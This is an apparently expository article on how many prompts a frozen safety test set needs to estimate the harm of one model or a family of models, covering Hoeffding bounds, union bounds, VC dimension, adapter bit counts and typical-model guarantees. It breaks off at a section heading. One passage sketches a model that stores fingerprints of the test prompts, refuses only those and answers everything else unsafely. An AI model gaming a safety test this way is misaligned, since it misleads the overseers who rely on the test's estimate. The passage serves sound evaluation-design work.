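# Estimating the average harm of a family of models from one frozen test set: sample size, reuse and adaptive red-teaming

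## What a frozen test set is asked to estimate

A frozen test set is a set of inputs that an evaluator draws once and runs, unchanged, through every model under study. In AI safety the inputs are usually prompts, and the evaluator wants to know how often, or how badly, a model's replies do harm. Nobody can run a model on every prompt that users might type, so the evaluator uses the average harm on a sample to estimate the average over all of them. An opinion poll likewise uses a thousand randomly chosen respondents to estimate the views of millions, within a margin of error that depends on how many respondents there are and how the pollster chose them.

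Developers usually have several models to test. Training produces a series of checkpoints (saved snapshots of the model), and one base model can have hundreds of fine-tunes, which are versions trained further for particular uses. Drawing and checking new prompts for each would take a lot of work. Sharing a test set also makes comparisons more precise, because a sample that happens to elicit more harm from one model tends to do the same for another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. By his formula, if two models' scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the estimated difference. However, a sample of prompts that gives an accurate estimate for one model may give a misleading one for another.

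### Harm in all traffic and harm on the sample

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants to know how harmful its replies are in ordinary use. Some of the prompts users send are common, but most are nearly unique, and the frequencies of all these prompts make up the input distribution, D. The evaluator draws n prompts at random from D, sends each to the chatbot, and gives the prompt and reply to a judge, either a person or a second language model. The judge assigns each reply a harm score, which learning theorists call the loss, of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The judge could also give scores in between, such as 0.3 for a mildly harmful reply, and the mathematics would be the same.

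Two averages follow from this set-up. For a model f,

population harm: L(f) = the expected harm score of f's reply to a prompt drawn from D

test-set harm: L̂(f) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n, where hᵢ is the harm score on the i-th test prompt

If the judge marks each reply 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful, population harm is the share of all traffic that gets a harmful reply. The company cares about this share but can never observe it. If the evaluator tests 738 prompts and the judge marks 36 replies harmful, test-set harm is 4.9%.

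Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, describe evaluation as the same chain of prompt, output and judgement, and note that the evaluator sees only the judgement. Population harm therefore means harm as this particular judge marks it. If the judge marks one in five harmful replies as harmless but never marks a harmless reply as harmful, a true rate of 10% will be measured as about 8%, whether the test set has a thousand prompts or a million, because more prompts reduce sampling error but not the judge's systematic error.

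*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for putting error bars on evaluations, notes that researchers have mostly reported test-set averages as if they were exact. But on a benchmark of a few thousand items, sampling error alone could often explain a 2-point gap between two models.

Part of that noise comes from the choice of prompts and part from the replies, since a chatbot picks its words partly at random and may answer the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time. Miller separates the two. Write p(x) for the expected harm score on prompt x, and σ²(x) for the variance of the score around p(x) when the chatbot answers x again and again. The variance of test-set harm is then

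(variance of p(x) across prompts + average of σ²(x)) / n.

Collecting several replies to each prompt shrinks only the second term. In Miller's worked example, where p(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two replies per prompt cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, which is why sample-size formulas are based on the number of prompts.

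### How many prompts one model needs

An evaluator has to choose two numbers before calculating a sample size. The tolerance, ε, is the largest error the evaluator will accept in the estimate. The failure probability, δ, is the chance that an unlucky draw of prompts produces a larger error. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes estimating performance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence as a common goal in evaluating language models. For that goal, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

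Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, connects these numbers to n. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for sums of independent variables with any finite bounds. For the average of n independent harm scores between 0 and 1 it becomes

P( |L̂(f) − L(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The exponential follows from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches a level c > 0 with probability at most its mean divided by c. Let Z be the amount by which the total of the n scores exceeds its expected value. Applying the inequality to e^(sZ), for some s > 0, bounds the chance that Z ≥ nε by e^(−snε) times the mean of e^(sZ). Because the scores are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, and because each score lies between 0 and 1, each factor is at most e^(s²/8). The resulting bound, exp(−snε + ns²/8), is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).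 The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the sample size for one model:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.689. A tolerance of 5 points (ε = 0.05) then takes 3.689/0.005, or about 740 prompts, and a tolerance of 1 point takes 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400. Rounded up to whole prompts, the formula gives:

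| Tolerance | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 265 | 381 |
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 6,623 | 9,502 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 |

The number of prompts needed depends more on the tolerance than on the confidence level. Making failure fifty times less likely roughly doubles the number of prompts, while making the tolerance five times tighter multiplies it by twenty-five. An evaluator can also use the formula to find the tolerance that a given number of prompts supports. A harm test with 164 prompts, the size of the coding test HumanEval, would support a tolerance of only about 11 points.

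*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives two other sample sizes for the same 1-point goal. It gets 10,000 examples from the bell-curve approximation, which is exact only as n grows without limit, and about 15,000 from Hoeffding's inequality. The 15,000 is lower than the 18,400 because it covers errors in only one direction, so ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ). It is enough for an evaluator concerned only that the test understates the harm.

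The Hoeffding figures are conservative because they must hold for any true harm rate. Scores of 0 and 1 vary most when half the replies are harmful. If the true rate is 5%, the normal approximation gives a 95% margin of about 1.6 percentage points on 738 prompts, compared with 5 points from Hoeffding's inequality.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator fixes n beforehand. Someone who watches the running average and stops once it looks settled has many chances to stop when the average is misleading. Wang and colleagues show that a procedure that can stop early needs on the order of (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε))/ε² test points, where the double logarithm accounts for the repeated checks. That term grows very slowly as ε shrinks, and stopping early can still reduce the total number of prompts when the tolerance is loose.

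The formula does not depend on the model, so a chatbot with a trillion parameters needs no more prompts than a keyword filter. Wu and colleagues stress that the validity of testing on independent samples depends on how the evaluator drew the inputs and requires no assumption about the model's internal structure. This is true for one model fixed in advance, but for a family of models it depends on what the evaluator means to claim.

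### One model, every model, or the average over models

"The average harm of this model family is 5%" can mean several things, because it averages over prompts and may also average over models. Suppose nine of ten fine-tunes of the chatbot give harmful replies to 1% of traffic, and the tenth, carelessly trained, does so for 41%. The mean across the ten is 5%, but none of them has a population harm close to 5%.

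An evaluator may want to estimate the harm L(f) of one model f, chosen before the test. A company about to deploy a particular fine-tune needs this estimate, and the sample size above is sufficient for it.

The evaluator may instead want to estimate the harm of every model, with all ten estimates within the tolerance at once. A regulator who clears each fine-tune separately needs this. So does a company that plans to ship whichever model scores best. An accurate estimate for a typical model is not enough for that company, because a model is more likely to score best if the sample happens to make it look less harmful than it is.

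The remaining target is the mean harm over a model distribution, a probability distribution Q that describes which models the evaluator expects to meet. In the example, Q gives each of the ten fine-tunes a weight of one tenth. If the evaluator can run all ten, they can average the ten harm scores for each prompt. Each average is between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, and 738 prompts give a tolerance of 5 points, just as they do for one model. If Q covers too many models to run, the evaluator can draw a new model from Q for each prompt, and the same calculation holds.

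Using many prompts does not make up for testing only a few models. An evaluator who picks three of the ten fine-tunes at random will miss the careless one seven times in ten and report a mean of about 1%, however many prompts the test contains. Even a perfect estimate of the mean would hide the 41% model from anyone about to use it.

### Where "for every model" stands in the sentence

The difference between estimating one model's harm and estimating every model's harm comes down to the order of two phrases. A per-model guarantee has the form

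for every model f: P( |L̂(f) − L(f)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and a uniform guarantee has the form

P( for every model f: |L̂(f) − L(f)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In both guarantees, the probability is over the draw of the test set and any randomness in the replies. Under the per-model guarantee, somebody names a model, the evaluator then draws the prompts, and the estimate is good with 95% probability. Up to 5% of possible draws can still give a bad estimate for that model, and the bad draws may differ from model to model. Under the uniform guarantee, at least 95% of draws give good estimates for all the models at once. With twenty models that each have only the per-model guarantee, the chance that at least one estimate is bad is at most 5% if the same draws are bad for every model, but it can reach 100% if no draw is bad for more than one. Dive into Deep Learning warns that someone testing 20 classifiers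 may be unable to rule out a misleading score for at least one of them.

An artificial family of models can satisfy the per-model guarantee and still fail the uniform one. Suppose that no single prompt makes up a noticeable share of traffic, and that for every possible set S of 738 prompts, the family contains a model that replies harmlessly to the prompts in S and harmfully to all others. If an evaluator picks one of these models and then draws a test set of 738 prompts, the draw will almost certainly contain nothing from S. Test-set harm will then be about 100%, which is close to the model's population harm, so the per-model guarantee holds for every member of the family. But whichever 738 prompts the evaluator draws, the family also contains the model built around exactly those prompts. The uniform guarantee therefore fails on every draw, because that model has a test-set harm of zero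 and a population harm of nearly 100%.

Published definitions differ on this point. Wu and colleagues define a successful evaluation by the per-model form. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025), on generative models, defines sample size by the uniform form, over a whole class of models or evaluation functions. *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces* (2026) also uses the uniform form, for classes of events whose probabilities must be estimated from one sample. All three use ε and δ, so the notation doesn't show which form is meant, and a reader who sees a claim of "within 5 points at 95% confidence" for a family of models has to check.

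Learning theorists call the uniform property uniform convergence, and the artificial family shows that some families of models lack it. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* that Vapnik and Chervonenkis found in 1971 that a family with yes-or-no scores has the property exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the family can produce every pattern of harmful and harmless results.

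### Conditions on the inputs, the scores and the models

Both kinds of guarantee depend on how the evaluator ran the test. The easiest condition to meet is that scores have known limits. If a judge grades from 0 to 10, the evaluator can divide by 10 to get scores between 0 and 1. Harm measured in money with no upper limit fails this condition, because the sample could miss a single loss that outweighs everything in it.

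The prompts must also be independent draws, but test sets often include several variants of one prompt. Suppose the 738 prompts are 82 scenarios, each in nine wordings, and the chatbot responds the same way to all nine. The evaluator then has only 82 independent observations, and the tolerance at δ = 0.05 is 15 points instead of 5. Miller measured the effect of such grouping on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage of text. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he accounted for the grouping.

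Independent draws are of little use if they come from the wrong distribution. The chatbot company can sample last month's logs, but its claim is probably about next month, and Wu and colleagues note that good performance under one distribution gives no principled guarantee about another. Many safety test sets are even further from the ideal, because people wrote the prompts for the purpose instead of sampling them. Miller handles such cases by assuming that the questions came from an infinite, unseen population. This makes it possible to calculate a margin of error, but that margin applies to the prompts that the same writers might have written. Drawing conclusions about harm among real users takes a separate argument, however large the sample.

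Finally, whoever builds or selects the models must not see the test inputs. Freezing the set does not ensure this, and the longer a set stays in use, the more chances developers have to learn from it. In adaptive reuse, developers choose or train later models using earlier results on the same test set, so the models come to depend on its particular prompts. In adaptive red-teaming, testers choose prompts based on how the model under test has responded, so the prompts are no longer independent draws from D.

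## How many test inputs a family of models needs

The 738 prompts that are enough for one chatbot may be too few for a company that plans to ship the best of ten fine-tunes, because all ten estimates have to be accurate at once. The number of prompts it needs depends on how many models the claim covers or, for an infinite family, on how freely the harm scores can vary from model to model.

### A list of models fixed in advance

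The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact that statisticians call the union bound. An evaluator with M models can therefore keep the total failure probability at δ by keeping each model's at δ/M. Putting δ/M in place of δ in the formula for one model gives

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

The ten fine-tunes need 1,199 prompts instead of 738. At δ = 0.05, longer lists need:

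| Models in the list | Tolerance of 5 points | Tolerance of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 18,445 |
| 10 | 1,199 | 29,958 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 52,984 |
| 1 million | 3,501 | 87,522 |
| 1 billion | 4,883 | 122,061 |

Making the list of models ten times longer requires about 460 more prompts at a tolerance of 5 points, and about 11,500 more at 1 point, however long the list already is. The increase is this small because the chance of a bad estimate for any one model falls exponentially as the number of prompts grows.

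The bound requires that nobody used the test prompts to build or choose the models on the list. It assumes nothing about how the models relate to each other, and the evaluator doesn't have to run them all. A company could test 1,000 checkpoints on 2,120 prompts and ship whichever scored best. With 95% confidence, that checkpoint's population harm is within 5 points of its test score. It is also at most 10 points above the lowest population harm of any checkpoint, since the test may have understated the shipped checkpoint's harm by up to 5 points and overstated the least harmful one's by up to 5.

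In the worst case, the number of prompts needed must grow with the logarithm of M. *The Empirical Mean is Minimax Optimal for Local Glivenko-Cantelli* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Weiss, 2025) recounts that for M models with yes-or-no scores, no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log M / n). This worst case occurs when the models fail independently of one another. A thousand copies of the same chatbot need only the 738 prompts that one copy needs, and a thousand neighbouring checkpoints are probably closer to copies than to independent models. The union bound ignores this overlap in failures, so it gives no finite sample size for an infinite family.

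### Infinite families and VC dimension

Suppose the company puts a filter in front of its chatbot. The filter gives each prompt a risk score between 0 and 1, and the chatbot refuses every prompt that scores above a threshold t. For simplicity, assume every prompt asks for dangerous help, so every answer is harmful and every refusal is harmless. Each value of t gives a different model, so the family is infinite and the union bound gives no finite sample size.

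The harm scores in this family can't vary much, though. If two prompts have risk scores of 0.3 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.2 refuses both, 0.5 answers only the first, and 0.7 answers both. No threshold answers the riskier prompt and refuses the other. The family can produce every pattern on a single prompt but never on two, so its VC dimension is 1. The family of filters that refuse only prompts between a lower and an upper threshold has a VC dimension of 2, because with three prompts no such filter can refuse the least and most risky while answering the one in between.

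For the single threshold, the population harm at t is the share of traffic with a risk score of at most t, so plotting it against t gives the cumulative distribution of risk scores. *How Much Data Is Enough?* presents the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which dates from 1956 and whose sharp constant Pascal Massart found in 1990. By this inequality, with n test prompts, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε at any threshold is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for one model, so 738 prompts are enough for all the thresholds at once.

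Most families have no such exact result. The general proof uses an imaginary second test set, called a ghost sample, of n prompts from the same distribution. Suppose some model's average harm on the test set differs from its population harm by more than ε. That model was singled out without using the ghost sample, so its average harm on the ghost sample is probably within ε/2 of its population harm. The two averages then differ by more than ε/2. If n is at least 2/ε², the chance that any model's test-set average is off by more than ε is therefore at most twice the chance that any model's two averages differ by more than ε/2.

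The gap depends only on a model's harm scores on the 2n prompts, so models with the same pattern of scores there count as one. As Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, the Sauer–Shelah lemma then turns an infinite union bound into a finite one. The lemma limits a family of VC dimension d to at most (2en/d)^d patterns on 2n prompts, where e ≈ 2.718. When n is much larger than d, this is a tiny fraction of the 2^(2n) conceivable patterns.

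It remains to bound the chance of a gap for one pattern. Both samples come from the same distribution, so tossing a coin to decide whether to swap each test prompt with its ghost counterpart changes none of the probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that these random swaps leave a gap above ε/2 is at most 2·exp(−nε²/8). Multiplying by the number of patterns, and by the factor of 2 from the first step, gives

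P( some model's estimate is off by more than ε ) ≤ 4·(2en/d)^d·exp(−nε²/8).

For a family of VC dimension 10, with a 5-point tolerance and δ = 0.05, this takes about 408,000 prompts. Much of that number comes from slack in the proof. Alon and colleagues recount how later work by Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand removed a logarithmic factor and arrived at a sample size of the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

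which is also the least that suffices for the hardest families. In the example this is about 5,200 prompts multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. It shows how the cost grows (ten times the VC dimension needs about ten times the prompts), but an evaluator who wants a number to plan with still has to use a bound with explicit constants.

### Graded harm scores

When the judge gives scores between 0 and 1, a family can produce infinitely many different scores on a single prompt, and most of the differences may be too small to matter. Theorists therefore count only differences of at least a chosen scale, γ. With γ = 0.2, one prompt counts if there is a cut-off, say 0.5, such that some model scores at least 0.6 on it and another scores at most 0.4. A larger set counts if each prompt can be given a fixed cut-off such that, for every way of labelling the prompts high or low,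 some model in the family scores at least γ/2 above the cut-off on each high prompt and at least γ/2 below it on each low one. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that counts.

In October 2026, Alon and colleagues proved that if this dimension is a finite number d, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to estimate the harm of every model in the family to within γ + ε. This is the same rate as for yes-or-no scores. They also showed that neither the rate nor the error can be improved in general for an evaluator who knows only d at scale γ.

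Collecting more prompts shrinks ε but not γ, so earlier results, which multiplied γ by a constant, were less useful. According to Aiyer and colleagues, the first general proof, in 1997, achieved an error of cγ for a constant c of at least 10, and a year later Bartlett and Long reduced c to any constant above 2. With γ at 2 points, the first result leaves an error of at least 20 points however large the test set is, and the second leaves just over 4. In 2025 Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice achieved the best sample size, but still with γ multiplied by a constant. Aiyer and colleagues achieved an error of γ + ε in May 2026, but with extra logarithmic factors in the sample size.

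To combine the two, Alon and colleagues replace the family, on any given test set, with a finite list of representative score vectors, so that every model's scores lie within about γ/2 of one of them. The length of the list depends on d, not on n. They then use chaining, which approximates each model by successively closer representatives and applies a union bound to the steps between them. In the classical version, the part that the representatives never capture is multiplied by 4 in the error, and the comparison with a ghost sample doubles the result, giving 4γ. Alon and colleagues choose the successive lists together, so that the steps shrink as the approximation improves. This reduces the factor to 1 and the error to γ.

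The remaining γ is unavoidable because the dimension at scale γ does not measure variation in scores smaller than γ. Suppose each prompt has a band of possible harm scores just under 0.2 wide, and the family contains a model for every way of choosing one score from each band. The family's fat-shattering dimension at scale 0.2 is zero. Yet for any test set, some model in the family scores at the bottom of the band on every test prompt and at the top on every other prompt, so the test understates that model's average harm by almost 0.2.

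The theorem assumes independent prompts and bounded scores, which an evaluator can arrange. It also needs an upper limit on d, and nobody can calculate one from a language model's behaviour. An evaluator could fine-tune models to produce random patterns of high and low scores on a set of prompts, but success would only show that d is at least the size of that set.

### Complexity of harm scores and number of parameters

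These bounds depend on the models only through their harm scores. Two models that write in different styles count as one if the judge gives them the same score on every prompt, and a filter with one adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of 1 however many parameters the chatbot behind it has. If the models' outputs are partly random, the evaluator can treat the random seed as part of the input, and the same reasoning applies.

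A family with few parameters can also be very complex. For example, each model in a family could have one parameter, a real number with infinitely many binary digits, and reply harmfully to prompt k in a numbered list of all possible prompts exactly when the k-th digit is 1. This family can produce every pattern of harmful and harmless replies on any set of prompts, so its VC dimension is infinite.

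More realistic networks lie between these extremes. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) show in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has a VC dimension of at most the order of LW·log(TW), where W is the number of weights, L the number of layers and T the input length. They also construct networks that nearly reach this limit, so the VC dimension can be much larger than the number of weights. With 8 billion weights and 32 layers, LW alone is about 2.6 × 10¹¹.

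Their theorem doesn't transfer directly to a deployed chatbot. They assume exact real-valued weights, no layer normalisation, and attention that looks only at the highest-scoring positions instead of blending all of them. Most current models don't meet these assumptions, which anyone can check against a model's published architecture. They also treat the network as a classifier that gives a single yes or no, whereas a harm score comes from a judge who reads a whole reply.

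### Counting bits

Computers store weights with limited precision, so any family of fine-tunes is finite, and an evaluator can go back to the union bound. With k weights of b bits each, there are at most 2^(bk) different models, which gives

n = (bk·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

Each bit in the file that distinguishes one model from another adds about 139 prompts to the required test set at a tolerance of 5 points, and about 3,466 at 1 point. The evaluator needs to know only the size of that file to use this bound.

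Many fine-tunes consist of an adapter, a small set of new weights that developers train while the original model stays frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that a LoRA adapter for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million weights at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32, while a compact variant, LoRA-XS, can have as few as 196. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes).

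With 16 bits per weight and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Weights that vary between models | Tolerance of 5 points | Tolerance of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 29,600 | 740,000 |
| 196 | 435,000 | 10.9 million |
| 1 million | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2.5 million | 5.5 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 8 billion | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ |

An evaluator could collect 29,600 prompts, so a uniform guarantee for all the 13-number adapters is feasible if the developers fix the base model and everything else about the adapter before the evaluator draws the prompts. At a million weights or more, the test would need more prompts than an evaluator could collect.

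These sample sizes are sufficient, but nothing shows that they are necessary. The count treats two models as different if they differ by a single bit, even when they give the same replies. It includes every setting of the weights, although nearly all settings produce gibberish and no training run would reach them. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities as if the estimates for two models never failed on the same draw of the test set.

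Experiments on memorisation suggest roughly how much the count exaggerates. Researchers train a model on random data, which it can't compress or guess, and measure how many bits it retains. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found 2 to 3.4 bits per weight for LoRA adapters, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 for small transformers. If only 2 of every 16 bits made a difference, a million adapter weights would still need 6.9 billion prompts at a tolerance of 1 point. An evaluator can't base a guarantee on the lower figure, because it reflects what certain training runs stored, and the family may contain models that those runs never reached.

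Tan and colleagues also found that adapters of the same size differ in capacity. Adapters attached to the feed-forward layers stored about 1.5 times as much as those attached to the attention layers on a small test model, and more than four times as much on Qwen2.5-0.5B. At equal accuracy on an addition task, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information about the particular training examples as the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. The family of models a developer could produce is therefore smaller than the bit count implies, by an amount that depends on the training recipe.

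### A model that behaves only on the test inputs

No number of prompts was enough for the artificial family with a model built around every possible test set. The same construction gives a minimum number of prompts for a family of finite VC dimension. Suppose a family can produce every pattern of harmful and harmless results on some set of 2n prompts, and that traffic consists of these prompts in equal shares. Whichever n of them the evaluator tests, some model in the family is harmful on all the prompts except those. That model scores zero on the test, but its population harm is at least 50%.

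Choosing the prompts carefully instead of at random doesn't help. If the family can produce every pattern on a set of 20n prompts, the hidden harm rises to at least 95%. If the VC dimension is d, a uniform guarantee with any tolerance below 50 points therefore needs more than d/2 prompts, whatever proof technique the evaluator uses.

Such a model needs little memory. A program could store a 64-bit fingerprint of each of 738 test prompts in less than 6 kilobytes, refuse any prompt whose fingerprint matches one of them, and pass everything else to a model with no safeguards. Its harm would be zero on the test set, but in traffic where almost every prompt is new, its population harm would be about the same as the unsafe model's. For a test of 18,445 prompts, the fingerprints would take up about 148 kilobytes. By comparison, a million 16-bit weights take up 2 megabytes.

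Adapters also seem to have enough capacity to produce any pattern of harmful and harmless responses on a test set. The rank-1 adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.15 million weights and stored about 2 bits in each, or 2.3 million bits in total. Specifying one harmful-or-harmless pattern on 36,890 prompts, twice the size of the larger test, takes 36,890 bits. This suggests but does not prove that such adapters can produce every pattern, since the experiment had them memorise random strings, not decide which meaningful requests to refuse.

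A developer who has never seen the prompts is unlikely to build such a model, because they would have to hit on exactly the right list by chance. This is why a guarantee can hold for most models even when it can't hold for every one.

### Estimators other than the plain average

The argument above applies to any estimator that uses only the test scores, however it combines them. A model that is harmless on all 2n prompts has the same test scores as one that is harmless only on the n tested prompts, so the estimator must give both models the same number. Their population harms are zero and at least 50%, so the estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points for one of them. A better estimator has to use information from outside the test.

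In *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli*, Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2025) study what such knowledge can achieve. Their opening example, applied to harm, has infinitely many models that each reply harmfully to half of all traffic, independently of one another. However many prompts the evaluator tests, some of these models will give no harmful replies to them, so the plain average underestimates their harm rate by 50 percentage points. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns one half is exactly right for every model, but only because the evaluator knew the rate beforehand.

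Their main theorem relaxes this requirement. A profile is a list of every model's population harm. For any tolerance, the evaluator must be able to write down a numbered, possibly infinite, sequence of candidate profiles, at least one of which is within that tolerance of the true profile for all models at once. The basic procedure checks the candidates in order and accepts the first one that agrees closely enough with the test averages of the first n models. The error goes to zero as the test set grows, but the theorem doesn't give a rate.

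Devale and colleagues give a finite-sample bound for families that a finite number of candidates, N, can represent at the required resolution. The expected largest error is at most 7ε once n exceeds ln(N/ε)/(2ε²). With 1,000 candidates, getting that error down to 1 point takes about 3.3 million prompts. Unlike the union bound, this bound allows the family to be infinite, but for a list of 1,000 models the plain average needs only 53,000 prompts.

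For language models, the larger obstacle is the list of candidates. The list amounts to a claim about the population harm of every model, which is what the evaluator set out to measure. The evaluator can use test results to rule out a candidate, but not to show that the truth is near one of the rest. Some prior knowledge of this kind is necessary, because no estimator works for some collections. Devale and colleagues give the example of infinitely many independent models whose harm rates may each be one third or two thirds.

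Cohen and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, no estimator succeeds on a family where the plain average fails, and the average comes close to the smallest possible worst-case error for a wide range of sample sizes. They assume that the models' results are independent of each other and that the harm rates approach 0 or 1 further down the infinite list. They also assume that the rates have no exploitable structure, so that if a model could have a rate of 10% it could also have one of 90%, whatever the rates of the others.

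An evaluator can test the independence assumption by checking whether models fail on the same prompts, as fine-tunes of one base model usually do. The symmetry assumption is also unrealistic for chatbots trained to be safe. These results therefore don't rule out a better estimator for real model families, but nobody has yet offered one that an evaluator could use.

In *Uniform Mean Estimation via Generic Chaining*, Bartl and Mendelson (2026) construct an estimator that improves on the average when losses have no upper limit and a few extreme values dominate. Up to constants, it is as accurate for such losses as if they followed a bell curve. The evaluator must know roughly how far apart any two functions in the family are, and large differences between them must not be too concentrated on rare inputs. The second condition is harder to meet for models that rarely differ. If two models with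 yes-or-no scores differ on one prompt in 10,000, the constant in that condition must be at least about 10. Bartl and Mendelson describe the procedure as "not computationally friendly". Harm scores between 0 and 1 have no extreme values, so the estimator's main advantage doesn't apply to them.

### Low-dimensional structure

More promisingly, models with billions of weights may differ in only a few ways that matter for harm. If harm scores also change smoothly as models vary in those ways, the evaluator can cover the space of possible models with a finite number of small balls and apply the union bound to the models at their centres. The evaluator then allows for a small difference between each model and its nearest centre.

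*How Much Data Is Enough?* works this out for systems such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions. The weights stay fixed, and the family consists of the classifiers that result from changing the descriptions. The paper assumes that scores are Lipschitz in the description's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the text), which means that moving the embedding by a distance r changes the score by at most K·r, for some constant K. It also assumes that the embeddings lie in a subspace of d dimensions. The sample size for N descriptions is then of the order of

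(N·d·log(K/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

again with an unspecified constant.

For a single description, or for a chatbot that differs only in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a cruder version of the argument has explicit constants. A ball of radius 1 in d dimensions can be covered by at most (3/ρ)^d balls of radius ρ. Setting ρ = ε/(4K) uses up half the tolerance on differences within a ball, and applying the union bound to the centres with the other half gives

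n = 2·(d·ln(12K/ε) + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

With 20 dimensions, K = 10, a 5-point tolerance and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 127,500 prompts. Each dimension adds about 6,200 prompts, while each 16-bit weight adds about 2,200 in the bit count. In this example, fewer prompts are needed only because there are 20 dimensions instead of millions of weights, and smoothness by itself doesn't reduce the number.

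The paper's evidence for such structure comes from measurements of text and image–text embeddings, especially medical ones, where most of the variation lies in a few directions. An evaluator could repeat this measurement for a collection of system prompts. Smoothness is harder to establish for a chatbot. If the chatbot always picks the most likely next word, a tiny change in its instructions can turn the first word of a refusal into the first word of an answer, and the harm score jumps from 0 to 1. Random word choice makes the expected score change continuously, but a long reply depends on hundreds of successive choices, so K could be very large. Comparing pairs of nearby prompts gives only a lower limit on K, and the bound needs an upper limit.

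The paper makes no claim about general model parameterisations, so fine-tunes that differ in their weights are further from what it covers. An evaluator could run a hundred fine-tunes on the same prompts and find that their harm scores vary along only five or six directions. This would describe those hundred, but the next developer may use different data or a different training method and produce a model whose scores differ from all of theirs in a new direction.

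## Guarantees for typical models, and what happens when the models change

When a family is too complex for a uniform guarantee, an evaluator can settle for accurate estimates on most models drawn from a distribution Q. The number of prompts needed doesn't depend on the family's complexity.

### Covering most models

Suppose the test misestimates a model whenever test-set harm is more than ε away from population harm. For any model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality keeps the chance of this below some δ. Picture a grid with a row for each model and a column for each test set that the evaluator might draw. Make each row as tall as its model is likely and each column as wide as its draw is likely, and shade every cell where the test set misestimates the model. The shading covers at most a share δ of each row, so it covers at most a share δ of the whole grid. The columns in which it covers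 more than a share η can therefore take up at most δ/η of the grid's width. In other words,

P( the test set misestimates more than a share η of the models ) ≤ δ/η.

To be 99% confident of misestimating at most 1% of models, an evaluator needs δ/0.01 = 0.01, so δ = 0.0001. At a tolerance of 1 point, the formula for one model then gives ln(20,000)/0.0002, or about 49,500 prompts. At a tolerance of 5 points, it gives 1,981 prompts.

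Covering all but 1% of a distribution of models takes as many prompts as the union bound requires for a list of 100 models, because both divide the allowed failure probability by 100. Covering all but one model in a million takes as many as a list of a million models, which is 3,501 prompts at 95% confidence and a tolerance of 5 points. If Q gives equal weight to M models and η is just below 1/M, even one misestimated model would exceed η, so the guarantee must cover all M models and the result is the union bound.

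The evaluator doesn't need to know Q, because the argument works for any distribution, provided the test prompts didn't influence which models developers produce. A test set drawn today therefore also gives accurate estimates for most of next year's models, as long as nobody leaks it and users keep sending the same kinds of prompts. Guaranteeing accuracy for every model at once is much harder. With graded harm scores, the family must have a finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale, a classical result that Alon and colleagues cite. The guarantee for most models holds even for a family that contains a model built around each possible test set, because the models built around the prompts drawn almost always make up a tiny share of Q.

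This guarantee is of little use to a company that tests 500 fine-tunes and ships the one with the lowest score. The test may misestimate five of the 500, and the model the company ships could easily be one of them.

The 1% is also a share of Q, not of users, so the misestimated models could include a rare kind that serves most of the traffic. An evaluator who cares about users can weight each model by its expected traffic. With 99% confidence, misestimated models then handle at most 1% of that traffic, so the estimate is accurate for any single model expected to handle more than 1% of it.

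### The mean harm over models

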